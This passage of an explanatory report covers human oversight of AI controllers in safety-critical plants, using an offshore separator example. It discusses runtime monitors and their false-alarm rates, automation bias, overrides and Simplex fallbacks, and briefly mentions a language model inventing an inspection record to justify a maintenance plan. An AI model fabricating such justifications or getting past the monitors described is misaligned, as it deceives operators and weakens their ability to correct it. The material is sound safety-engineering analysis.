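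An AI that only gives advice is easier to separate from the sensors. If it recommends a bad valve position and the operator follows the advice, the plant's ordinary control system still measures the level. But that system raises alarms only for the conditions its designers set, so the operator has to understand the process well enough to notice when anything else is going wrong.

Fully independent detection is practical where a few measurable quantities, such as level, pressure and temperature, define safe operation. An automatic safety function can then act when one of them crosses a limit, whatever the cause. Independence is much harder for an AI-written maintenance plan, where the first physical sign of a mistake may be a breakdown months later. Markussen and colleagues expect the lack of independent detection to limit where companies can safely introduce AI, and urge the industry to explore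 more automatic detection.

### What each kind of detector misses

Overseers can draw on several kinds of detector, each with different gaps.

| Detector | On the separator | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a process variable | An alarm when the level reaches 70 per cent | Small deviations, and dangers that no instrument measures |
| Comparison with a second method | A calculation of the level from inflow and outflow | Errors that affect both methods, such as a faulty flow meter |
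| Check for unfamiliar inputs | A warning when flow and pressure differ from the training data | Wrong outputs on inputs that look familiar |
| Human knowledge of the process | An operator who knows that the outlet should open during a surge | Small or fast changes, and anything the instruments don't show |

Limits on process variables work whatever caused the deviation, but they usually respond only after the AI's error has changed the process.

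Operators can sometimes catch an error before anyone acts on it by checking the AI's advice against a second method, such as a tool that does not use AI. Adelard suggests testing an AI-generated design in a simulation, or trying a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin, a computer model of the plant. This works well when checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, a simple flow calculation could show that the level in the separator must be rising, even though it could not run the separator as efficiently as the AI. If the two methods give different answers, the overseer still has to find out which one is wrong.

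Checks for unfamiliar inputs can miss some of them. For example, if the training data includes high flows and low pressures but never both at once, a check on each value separately would not flag an input that combines them. More sophisticated detectors examine combinations of values but, like the AI, depend on the training data. Adelard adds that these detectors can make the AI's predictions less accurate.

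Markussen and colleagues argue that a deep understanding of the process will usually be far more valuable to operators than an understanding of how the AI works. An operator can see that a closed outlet is wrong during a surge without knowing anything about neural networks. Adelard puts more weight on AI and data literacy, which it lists among the skills operators need. Markussen and colleagues have the better case for noticing a failure in progress, because the danger is in the process and its instruments may be the only independent evidence. Knowledge of AI is more useful for judging which outputs to doubt and for finding the cause afterwards.

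Before a system goes into use, engineers can check whether operators would be able to notice its failures. Markussen and colleagues recommend a detailed risk analysis where safety depends on an operator noticing a fault in a control function. The analysis should identify each unwanted condition and how a person could observe it without an alarm. If engineers cannot name a reading that would reveal a condition, they need to add an instrument or restrict what the AI does.

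### Diagnosing AI "pathologies"

Adelard expects that supervisors may also have to diagnose what is wrong with the AI, and describes this task in medical terms. A pathology is an unwanted pattern of AI behaviour that can lead to an error. Its causes are weaknesses in the algorithm, data or software that development and checking did not remove. Its symptoms are observable signs in the AI's output or user interface.

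One pathology is hallucination, in which a generative model produces plausible but false content. For example, a language model might justify a maintenance plan by citing an inspection that never took place. The symptom would be that nobody can find the inspection record. Another pathology is data drift, whose symptoms include a growing gap between predictions and results. A classifier can also be consistently wrong because it relies on an irrelevant feature. For example, a corrosion detector might have learned to recognise the lighting in photographs of corroded pipes. Its results would then change if somebody replaced the lamp.

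These categories help supervisors learn which problems to expect from each type of AI. But Adelard acknowledges that some pathologies have no distinguishable symptoms, since a wrong answer can look as plausible as a right one. Supervisors also don't yet have a complete list of pathologies, and Adelard recommends research to establish a broad base of known ones. Supervisors may also mistake a highly autonomous AI's first steps for a failure when it is pursuing its goal by an unusual but sound route.

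It is therefore unrealistic to expect an operator to diagnose the AI while the separator is filling. Adelard's list of error-handling steps suggests a better way to divide the work between operators and engineers. It distinguishes "problem detection", the concern that something may be wrong, from "error detection", the realisation that there is an error, and "error explanation", locating the error and its causes. Four minutes after the valve closes, the operator needs only to suspect a problem, which is enough reason to check the valve and open it by hand. Engineers can work out later whether the cause was drift or a gap in the training data.

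Adelard wants operators to challenge the system whenever they feel it is necessary, even if the investigation finds no fault. They will do this only if the company accepts some unnecessary checks. If managers complain about every concern that proves unfounded, operators will soon wait until they are certain, which may be too late.

### Why most alarms can be false

A runtime monitor, a separate automatic function that checks the AI's inputs, outputs or effects, can draw attention to errors that people would miss. But when dangerous outputs are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is dangerous, and the monitor flags 95 per cent of the dangerous outputs and 2 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 100,000 outputs, it would flag 95 dangerous ones and 1,998 sound ones.

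| | Dangerous outputs | Sound outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| No alarm | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, about 1 in 22, are real. The monitor rarely flags a sound output, but there are so many sound outputs that false alarms far outnumber the real dangers.

An overseer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 95 per cent of the time, so experience wrongly teaches overseers to ignore alarms. If an overseer gets tired of false alarms and examines only a random half of all alarms, the share of dangerous outputs that the monitor and overseer catch together falls from 95 per cent to about 48. More alarms could then make the system less safe.

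Reducing false alarms increases the overseer's trust in the monitor more than catching the last few errors does. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of sound outputs instead of 2 per cent, about half its alarms would be real. If it caught every dangerous output but still flagged 2 per cent of sound ones, only 4.8 per cent of its alarms would be real.

Engineers could also require two monitors to agree before an alarm sounds. If both had the original error rates and made their mistakes independently, about 69 per cent of alarms would be real. However, about 10 in every 100 dangerous outputs would trigger no alarm, compared with 5 with one monitor. If both monitors used the same sensor, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and most of the benefit would disappear.

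False alarms matter less when they are quick to check. If the overseer can compare each one with an independent reading in 10 seconds, the 2,093 alarms take less than six hours in total. If each needs a 10-minute investigation, they take almost 350 hours, and the overseer will probably start skipping some.

The five dangerous outputs that raise no alarm are even harder to find. Only about 1 in 20,000 outputs without an alarm is dangerous, so an overseer has little reason to examine any particular one. Finding them depends on the other detectors, such as the level alarm or an operator's sense that the process is behaving oddly.

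### How people respond to wrong advice

Researchers studied how people notice failures in aviation and other automated work long before today's AI. Markussen and colleagues summarise findings about people who are "out of the loop", meaning that they are no longer actively processing information or making decisions. These people become less alert as their mental resources run down. They also become complacent, assuming that everything is fine, and more prone to automation bias. The better the automation works, the less likely they are to take over in a critical situation.

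*Black Box Warning* (2023), an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites an argument by Skitka and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to consider all the information they have. This limits the value of independent instruments, such as a separate level sensor, because they help only if the operator looks at them.

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice or to overlook a problem the machine has not flagged. The medical evidence mostly concerns wrong advice. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. In 10 per cent, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

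The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured how much experience protects people from an AI's errors. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

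| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The review points out that these figures do not transfer directly to clinical practice, because the AI was simulated. Its 30 per cent error rate was also high. Users might soon stop trusting a real product that made so many errors, although they might be less prepared for rarer ones.

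Language models may make the problem worse because they express wrong answers fluently. Markussen and colleagues warn that realistic language can make a plan seem convincing, and that people who use chatbots for low-risk office work may carry relaxed habits into dangerous work. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers the effect of fluency plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 that tested how physicians respond to a language model's errors. The 44 participants had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. One group received error-free recommendations,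 while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

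These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the flawed group still received correct advice on half its cases. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the gap in the accuracy of first-choice diagnoses was about 29 percentage points on the three cases with wrong advice. Consulting the AI was also optional, and only about 70 per cent of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

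The trial is good evidence that physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. It does not show whether the training helped, because there was no untrained group, or whether flawed AI is worse than no AI, because everyone had access to recommendations. The sample was small, and written cases leave out the patient, who might say something that contradicts the advice. ChatGPT-4o has since been superseded, but this matters little because the researchers planted the errors themselves and measured how people responded to them.

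*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports another experiment that did include a baseline. In this simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below baseline, while correct advice greatly improved their decisions. A willingness to follow the AI can therefore help in most cases but do harm in the few where the AI is wrong and the overseer is most needed.

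None of these experiments closely resembles the separator. The participants were given a recommendation and knew they had to make a decision, whereas the operator has to notice a rare failure during routine work, possibly with no alarm. The results show that people often fail to reject wrong advice even when they are paying attention to the task. A company cannot use them to estimate how often its operators would notice a silent failure.

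### When explanations and uncertainty displays help

A common proposal is to have the AI explain its outputs. Adelard says that an explanation should help operators verify an output or detect a problem, but that current AI cannot meaningfully explain why it produced a given output. Some simpler models, such as decision trees, are easier to follow. A language model can explain its own advice, but that explanation is also a model output and may be wrong.

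The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of an AI's output do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. These findings suggest that an explanation helps people notice errors when it makes the output easier to check, but increases their reliance on the AI when it only makes the output more convincing.

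Suppose the separator's AI explains that it closed the outlet because the inflow is 60 cubic metres an hour. If an independent flow meter reads 150, the operator can tell at once that something is wrong. But if the AI explains only that the new valve position "improves separation under current conditions", she has nothing to check that against, and the technical language may reassure her. Even a checkable explanation can leave out the important fact, such as a surge that the AI did not register.

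In an emergency, a plain display of what the AI is doing may be more useful than an explanation of its reasons. Markussen and colleagues distinguish explainability, which covers the logic behind an output, from transparency, which covers what the system is doing now and plans to do next. For urgent decisions, they suggest showing a few essential values. On the separator, these could be the inflow, the independently measured level and the valve position, which would be enough to show that the outlet is shut during a surge.

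Uncertainty displays direct the overseer's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, combines baseline accuracy figures with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case, for a randomised trial with ChatGPT-5.1. The accuracy figures can remind physicians that the model makes mistakes, and the colours can show them which cases to check more closely.

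The colours can help or harm, depending on how well they match the AI's errors. Take the overseer from the previous part, who rejected 30 of 50 dangerous recommendations without such a display. Suppose she now checks every recommendation marked red and accepts every one marked green. If 40 of the 50 dangerous ones are red, she can catch up to 40. If conditions have changed and only 15 are red, she accepts the other 35 and can catch at most 15, half as many as she caught without the display.

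A company should therefore test explanations and displays with the people who will use them. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, propose measuring how well overseers detect wrong outputs and comparing different interfaces. On a simulator, the company could mix wrong outputs with correct ones and see how many of the wrong ones its operators catch with and without the display. The test should include wrong outputs that the display marks as reliable, because an operator who catches only flagged errors has not shown that they can detect a failure the display misses.

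## Taking control and reaching a safe state

An operator who suspects that the AI has failed must keep the failure from causing harm. The best way to do this depends on which parts of the system still work and whether the process is safe when it stops.

### Five ways to intervene

An overseer can disregard an AI output, correct it, restrict what the AI may do, hand the process to another controller, or shut the process down. The table lists these interventions from mildest to most severe.

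| Intervention | On the separator | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard an output | The operator ignores advice to close the outlet valve | The ordinary controls, and a process that is safe without the AI's output |
| Correct an output | The operator enters a different valve position | The AI system's software, which has to accept the new value and keep to it |
| Restrict the AI's mode | The operator changes the AI from controlling the valve to giving advice | The function that enforces the mode, and a person or controller to take over the valve |
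| Switch to an independent controller | A conventional controller takes over the outlet valve | The changeover switch, the second controller, its level sensor and the outlet valve |
| Shut the process down | The operator closes the inlet | The shutdown logic and the inlet valve, and a process that is safe when stopped |

Operators can disregard an output only if the AI just gives advice. If the AI moves the valve itself, they have to choose one of the other four options.

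Correcting an output and restricting the mode usually rely on the AI system's own software. A faulty controller might accept the operator's new valve position and then close the valve again at its next calculation. Switching controllers or shutting down can bypass that software. These two interventions are therefore safer when an operator does not know how much of the AI system has failed, even though they may reduce or stop production.

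Adelard wants users to be able to edit parameters, refine an output or return the AI system to a trusted earlier state. Returning to an earlier state suits a maintenance plan, because planners can restore last month's version before anyone acts on the new one. It is less useful for a physical process, because restoring yesterday's version of the separator's controller would not drain the liquid that has built up since the valve closed.

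### Why an override needs its own hardware

The separator's override is not an independent barrier if it runs on the AI controller's computer. Markussen and colleagues apply this rule whatever caused the unsafe state. If the override is a button on the operator's screen, for example, the computer has to receive the button press, process it and send a new command to the valve. If the computer has frozen, overheated or lost power, or if an attacker has taken it over, the valve stays shut. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several barriers at once.

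The button may work if the only problem is a gap in the AI's training data, but the company cannot assume that every failure will be of this kind. Operators may not be able to tell at the time which kind of failure has occurred, because a damaged computer that is still running can produce errors that look like software faults. The company can keep the button as a convenience, but should not count it as a separate barrier in its safety calculations.

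An independent override could be a hard-wired switch that disconnects the AI's signal from the outlet valve and connects a second controller with its own sensor and power supply. Both controllers would still use the same valve, so neither could open it if it jammed. For this reason, the high-level trip closes a different valve at the inlet.

The operator is part of this barrier too. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), a paper from the energy company Equinor, distinguishes technical barrier elements, such as the switch, from operational ones, the safety-critical tasks that people perform. An independent switch doesn't help if the operator relies on a false reading from the AI to decide whether to use it.

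### Four strategies for software that may fail

Engineers had to manage faulty software long before they used AI. Markussen and colleagues describe four strategies for doing so and consider them relevant to AI as well.

The first is an independent control function, a second controller that can keep the process running safely if the main one fails. Companies usually need this where a complete stop would be dangerous.

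The second strategy is to use independent safety functions. They shut the process down and override the control functions, so the separator's AI cannot reopen an inlet that the trip has closed.

The third strategy is to restrict operations to limit the harm if a failure escalates. For example, a company can keep people out of the area under a crane while it is lifting. This protects them even if nobody notices that the crane's software has failed, whereas an override or shutdown works only if something or someone detects the problem. However, the restriction has to be in place before the failure, and it does not protect the crane or its load.

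The fourth strategy is to develop the control function to such a high standard that it can be trusted to work continuously. This is the most demanding strategy, and it is typical of aviation, railways and cars, where the first three cannot reduce the worst risks enough. In commercial aviation, the threshold for a failure to count as "extremely improbable" is one in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). Testing alone cannot show that complex software meets this threshold because engineers can't try every combination and sequence of inputs. Years of safe operation cannot show it either, because future inputs may be new.

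The Norwegian petroleum industry combines the first three strategies. Markussen and colleagues consider this far easier in many cases than showing that an AI is safe by itself. How much easier it is depends on whether the independent function starts automatically or a person has to start it.

If the safety function activates automatically, the company may not need to predict what the AI will do, provided that a few measurements fully describe safe operation. The AI still has to learn to stay away from the limits that trigger the function, or it will cause unnecessary shutdowns.

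With manual activation, the company must show that the operator could notice each dangerous failure without an alarm and would still have time to respond. If the replacement controller is manual, the operator must also be able to use it in all operating conditions.

The standards that Markussen and colleagues cite also limit how much risk reduction a company can claim for a human response. If a control function has not been developed to a safety standard, the company must assume it will have a dangerous undetected fault more often than once in ten years. A barrier that a person has to activate should count for no more than a tenfold reduction in risk. If the operator is the only barrier, the company therefore cannot claim that such faults will escalate less often than once a century for each separator, or once every two and a half years across forty separators.

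Adding AI to a control system may therefore mean changing the safety system around it. Markussen and colleagues give the example of having to replace human activation with automatic activation, which may require new types of sensors and more advanced logic. A company should include that expense when deciding whether the AI is worth having.

### When stopping is not safe

The separator is an easy case because its crew can close the inlet and leave the vessel alone. The rig on thrusters, which relies on dynamic positioning, is harder. Markussen and colleagues cite ballasting, which moves water between tanks to keep a rig stable, as another case where a total stop is not safe.

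If the crew simply stopped a faulty dynamic positioning system, wind and current would push the rig away from the well. The crew needs a replacement controller that can take over at once, working thrusters, and a position measurement that does not come from the faulty system. Manual control might be enough in calm water, but the company would have to show that a person could also hold the rig in place during a storm.

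Some vehicles have to keep moving even in a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues describe fallback plans in which an aeroplane flies in a safe circle or a spacecraft enters a safe orbit. These states may be safe only for a time. An aeroplane, for example, can circle only while it has fuel.

Failure can also become unavoidable before a system has broken any limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not crashed, but no driver or controller could now prevent a crash. Engineers must therefore check both that the process is within its limits now and that the available controller can keep it there.

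The safe action can also depend on the circumstances. Pulling over is normally sensible for a driverless car, but after a 2023 collision in San Francisco, a Cruise car stopped and then pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath. A company has to work out in advance which state is safe in each situation, and how the system or its overseer will identify the situation.

### How a monitor hands over to a fallback

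Engineers can automate the switch to a fallback, the simpler controller, procedure or person that takes over when the AI is disconnected. The Simplex architecture is a well-known design for this. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as an architecture for process-control systems and dates it to about 20 years earlier.

Simplex has an advanced controller, which may be an AI, and a baseline controller that engineers have verified in advance. A decision module, a kind of runtime monitor, selects which controller commands the process. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

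The fallback on the separator could be the conventional level controller. Suppose it needs two minutes to open the outlet valve fully, and the open valve can drain liquid faster than any expected surge brings it in. The company wants the fallback to keep the level below 80 per cent so that the trip does not have to shut the process down.

Every 30 seconds, the monitor reads the level from an independent sensor and checks whether the fallback could still keep the process safe. It does not need to assess whether the AI's command is the best one. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of states in which the fallback can keep the process safe the recoverable region. If the level rises by at most two percentage points a minute, it can rise by up to four while the valve opens, so the separator is recoverable as long as the level is below 76 per cent.

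**The switching rule.** The monitor has to switch before the process leaves the recoverable region. Since the level can rise by one point between checks, the monitor switches when it reads 75 per cent or more. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this common method, in which the safety margin depends on how fast the process can change and the time until the next check. Phan and colleagues also describe two alternatives, in which the monitor either simulates the effect of the AI's next command or calculates all the states the process could reach before the next check. These methods may avoid some unnecessary switches, but they need a good model of the process.

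A fallback is safe only under the conditions for which engineers have verified it. Phan and colleagues illustrate this with a ground rover whose fallback is to brake as hard as possible. The rover's stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is speed and a is maximum deceleration. At 4 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it needs 4 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 3 metres away, switching to the fallback will not prevent a collision.

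The separator's fallback also has a limit. If the level rose by three points a minute instead of two, it could pass 82 per cent before the valve was fully open, and the trip would have to close the inlet. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee based on a model no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from it, so the company still needs the trip.

**The return rule.** If the monitor returned control to the AI as soon as the level fell to 74.9 per cent, the AI could close the valve again and the two controllers might alternate indefinitely. In traditional Simplex, according to Phan and colleagues, the fallback stays in control permanently. Later designs, such as the one in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), can switch back when the system is safe and stable. Phan and colleagues make the return rule stricter than the switching rule.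 They require the process to be well away from the switching limit, or a simulation to show that the AI would not soon trigger another switch.

Hobbs and colleagues call a system "latched" if it keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a person having assessed the problem. This suits the separator, because a level of 55 per cent shows that the vessel has recovered, but the AI may still be faulty.

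In the familiar surge, the alarm would sound after 10 minutes and the monitor would switch after 12.5. The outlet valve would be fully open by 14.5 minutes, with the level at no more than 79 per cent. If the crew instead started a manual switch when the alarm sounded and needed five minutes to complete it, the trip would already have closed the inlet.

In Adelard's diagrams of monitoring and recovery, a problem may push the AI outside its normal operational envelope while it is still safe and effective. The AI may then recover without help, but monitors should intervene when it is no longer safe or no longer effective. For example, the separator's AI might tolerate an inflow slightly above the agreed limit, but a level of 75 per cent requires a switch. Simplex adds a way to calculate how early that switch has to happen.

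Adelard doubts that many AI systems can have a conventional backup. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) partly answers this doubt, because it says the fallback in a Simplex system only has to keep the process safe, not match what the AI does. The separator's conventional controller may waste energy and still be an adequate fallback. Adelard's objection remains strong where even a safe response requires difficult judgement, such as deciding where a driverless car can stop in heavy traffic.

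*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the fallback with checks during operation. The fallback can then be a neural network or another controller that works well but is difficult to verify.

A plant with several AI controllers also needs more than a separate monitor and fallback for each one. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* points out that interactions between components can defeat this approach. For example, if the separator's fallback opens the outlet to protect the compressor, it may overfill the next vessel.

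### Switching too late and switching needlessly

Switching to the fallback early leaves more room for error but takes the AI out of use more often. If the separator's monitor switched at 65 per cent instead of 75, the fallback could cope with a level rising by six points a minute instead of two. But the fallback would also take over during many harmless swings that the AI could have handled.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how designers approached this problem in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which monitors a human pilot rather than an AI. If a fighter jet is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS rolls the wings level and pulls up. The designers' requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. This order proved critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably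 lead pilots to turn the system off, leaving them with no protection.

In a 1995 study to decide when the system should pull up automatically, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers measured how much time was left before a pull-up would only just clear the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. They judged that an automatic pull-up with less time left than that would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

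The balance is different for other machines. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a lift door closing on a person is much worse than one reopening needlessly. For the separator, a needless switch to the fallback may only reduce efficiency, while a needless shutdown stops production. The company can therefore set the limit for switching to the fallback cautiously and leave more room before the limit for shutdown.

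A monitor can also adjust the AI's command instead of switching controllers. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that choose the safe command closest to the one the main controller issued. These filters give smoother control and interfere less than switching does, but they are more complex and generally need more computing power. They also leave the AI in control, so someone still has to find out why the filter keeps correcting it.

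### Should a person or a machine start the response?

Auto GCAS shows the value of automatic activation. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under 10 seconds. His instructor saw the dive from another aircraft and called three times for him to recover, but could not control the student's jet. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS pulled the jet up, and it recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

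Automatic functions can act faster than people and do not depend on anyone being alert. They also respond the same way each time, which makes them easier to test. But they act only on conditions their designers chose, and bad data can make their response dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a navigation failure could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The designers therefore had to make the system check its supporting equipment and stay inactive if any of it had failed. They also had to rule out automatic pull-ups during landing and aerial refuelling.

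The main argument for human activation is that people can respond to situations nobody anticipated. If a technician reports that the pipe below the separator is shaking violently while every instrument reading is normal, no automatic function will act, but the operator can shut the process down. Markussen and colleagues acknowledge that in many operations no automatic function can detect every dangerous condition, so safety depends on this kind of judgement.

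However, automation bias and workload can both weaken that judgement. Markussen (2024), in *Responsible use of AI i the petroleum industry*, warns that people perform poorly when their mental workload is too low or too high. An operator who takes over from a failed AI may go from one extreme to the other within seconds. Ringstad and colleagues more broadly criticise approaches that treat people as the ultimate barrier and assume that effective oversight is possible.

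These arguments mostly concern different failures, so a company can use both automatic and human activation. The case for automatic activation is stronger where instruments can measure the danger and engineers know the safe response. People are more useful for the remaining dangers, but the company should not assume that they will catch all of them. Markussen and colleagues also suggest that AI could one day activate safety functions that only people can activate today. Used alongside human activation, AI could catch some failures that the operator misses, but it could also cause more needless shutdowns.

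Designers must then decide whether a person may block the automatic response as well as start it. On the separator, the operator should be able to close the inlet early but has little reason to stop the trip from closing it, since a needless shutdown is safe. In an aircraft, a needless manoeuvre can be dangerous, so pilots can interrupt Auto GCAS, start its manoeuvre themselves or switch the system off.

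### Confusion over who is in control

When a person, an AI and a fallback system can all move the same valve, the operator may not know which of them is in control. Ringstad and colleagues warn that bringing AI into existing work can confuse people about what each of them should do and who is responsible.

On the separator, the operator might open the outlet valve by hand without disconnecting the AI, which then closes it again. She may think the valve is faulty and spend several minutes investigating it. A single switch that gives her control and disconnects the AI would prevent this.

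The opposite mistake is for everybody to assume that someone else is in control. Suppose the AI normally reduces the flow from the wells when the level is high, but the fallback controls only the outlet valve. After an automatic switch to the fallback, the operator may believe that the AI is still limiting the flow. Because a fallback can do less than the AI, the handover message has to show the operator which of the AI's tasks the fallback has not taken over.

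Even an intervention that starts well can make things worse. An operator may be right to open the outlet fully during a surge, but if she leaves it open after the surge has passed, the level can fall dangerously low. She could also overreact to a delay. If the valve takes two minutes to open, the level may keep rising at first, and she may shut down the process because she thinks the fallback has failed.

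Auto GCAS reduces some of this confusion by signalling to the pilot when its manoeuvre starts and ends. Pilots also know the manoeuvre from their training, which helped them accept the system. The separator's display could similarly show whether the AI, the fallback or the operator controls the valve, what position the valve is moving to and how long that should take. Operators also need to practise taking control and handing it back, including in cases where the AI, the fallback and the operator would each put the valve in a different position.

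## How quickly and reliably people can intervene

An override or a shutdown switch prevents harm only if somebody uses it correctly and in time. Before an AI system goes into use, engineers can estimate how long a person will take to respond and how likely they are to make a mistake, and then decide how much to rely on them.

### Adding up the time

A human response has five stages. An instrument gives a signal, the operator notices it, works out what it means and acts, and then the process responds. The response is fast enough only if:

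time to signal + time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act + time for the process to respond < process safety time

So far the separator's operator has had 20 minutes to respond, which is generous. The company has moved the alarm down to 60 per cent to give more warning, but suppose a much larger surge raises the level by 20 percentage points a minute. Liquid would then reach the gas line two minutes after the alarm. The outlet valve takes two minutes to open, which is too slow, so the operator has to shut off the wells.

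| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| The level reaches 60 per cent and the alarm sounds | 30 seconds |
| The operator notices the alarm | 15 seconds |
| She works out that the outlet is shut and that she has to stop the inflow | 40 seconds |
| She gives the command | 15 seconds |
| The well valves close | 30 seconds |
| Total | 130 seconds |

The response takes 10 seconds too long. If the company cuts the diagnosis by 20 seconds, the total falls to 110 seconds, which meets the condition. It could do this by showing the inflow and the valve position next to the alarm, or by instructing operators to shut off the wells first and investigate afterwards. The second option would cause some needless shutdowns, but on the separator these would only result in lost production.

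A margin of 10 seconds is still thin because response times vary. Suppose the total averages 110 seconds and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. About 31 per cent of responses would then take longer than 120 seconds. The company would have to reduce the average to about 94 seconds to bring late responses down to 1 in 10. It should therefore compare the process safety time with its operators' slow responses, not their average.

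The independent trip acts when the level reaches 80 per cent, which takes 90 seconds in this surge. Even the faster operator would finish responding after that, so her response matters only if the trip has failed.

### How much time different industries allow

Industries differ enormously in how much time they give people to respond.

| Setting | Usual minimum time for a person to act | What protects people in the meantime |
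|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant accident | About 30 minutes | Automatic safety systems |
| Process-industry alarm | About 10 minutes | Sometimes nothing except the operator |
| Automated lane keeping | 10 seconds | The car, which keeps driving and can stop by itself |

Nuclear designers commonly follow a 30-minute rule: automatic systems must keep the plant safe for the first half hour of an accident without operator action. In the process industries, a common rule of thumb is to count an operator's response to an alarm as a safeguard only if the operator has at least 10 minutes to complete it.

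UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the minimum time drivers have to take back control from an automated lane-keeping system. These systems steer and control speed on motorway-type roads, and the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes them as being in primary control while they do so. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand". If the driver does not respond, the car slows to a stop by itself, but it must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre. The driver may have been watching a film, so the regulation also requires the car to switch off any such display as soon as it issues the demand.

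Ten seconds is enough for many drivers to take back control from an automated car, but not for all. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton reviewed 25 earlier studies, in which drivers took about 3 seconds on average to respond. In their own simulator experiment, 26 drivers either watched the road or read a magazine, and under no time pressure they took from about 2 to about 26 seconds. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. These times measure only how soon drivers took back control, and a driver who has done so may still not know what is in the next lane.

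The regulation does not depend on drivers responding quickly. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds, and the system has to drive safely over that distance and then stop if nobody takes over. Despite the different response times, the rule for cars is similar to the nuclear rule, since in both cases a machine keeps the situation safe until a person is ready. The process alarm allows 10 minutes, but it is the weaker arrangement wherever there is no automatic trip to shut the process down if the operator fails to act.

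### One person overseeing many systems

The timing condition assumes that the overseer is free when the signal arrives, which is a poor assumption if the same person oversees many systems.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, employs remote assistance agents who answer questions from its cars but do not watch the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to a shared pool of agents, one of them answers, and the car's software decides whether to follow the advice. In a letter to a US senator, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says that answers take "a matter of seconds" on average and that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent replies. According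 to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, though they have since loosened the rule.

The ratio alone is a poor guide to whether there are enough people, because the workload also depends on how often each car needs help and how long each request takes to answer. In an invented fleet, one overseer is responsible for 20 cars. Each car needs help once every 100 minutes, and each request takes two minutes to answer. The overseer gets 12 requests an hour and spends 24 minutes answering them, so she is busy 40 per cent of the time. A manager might conclude that she could take on more cars.

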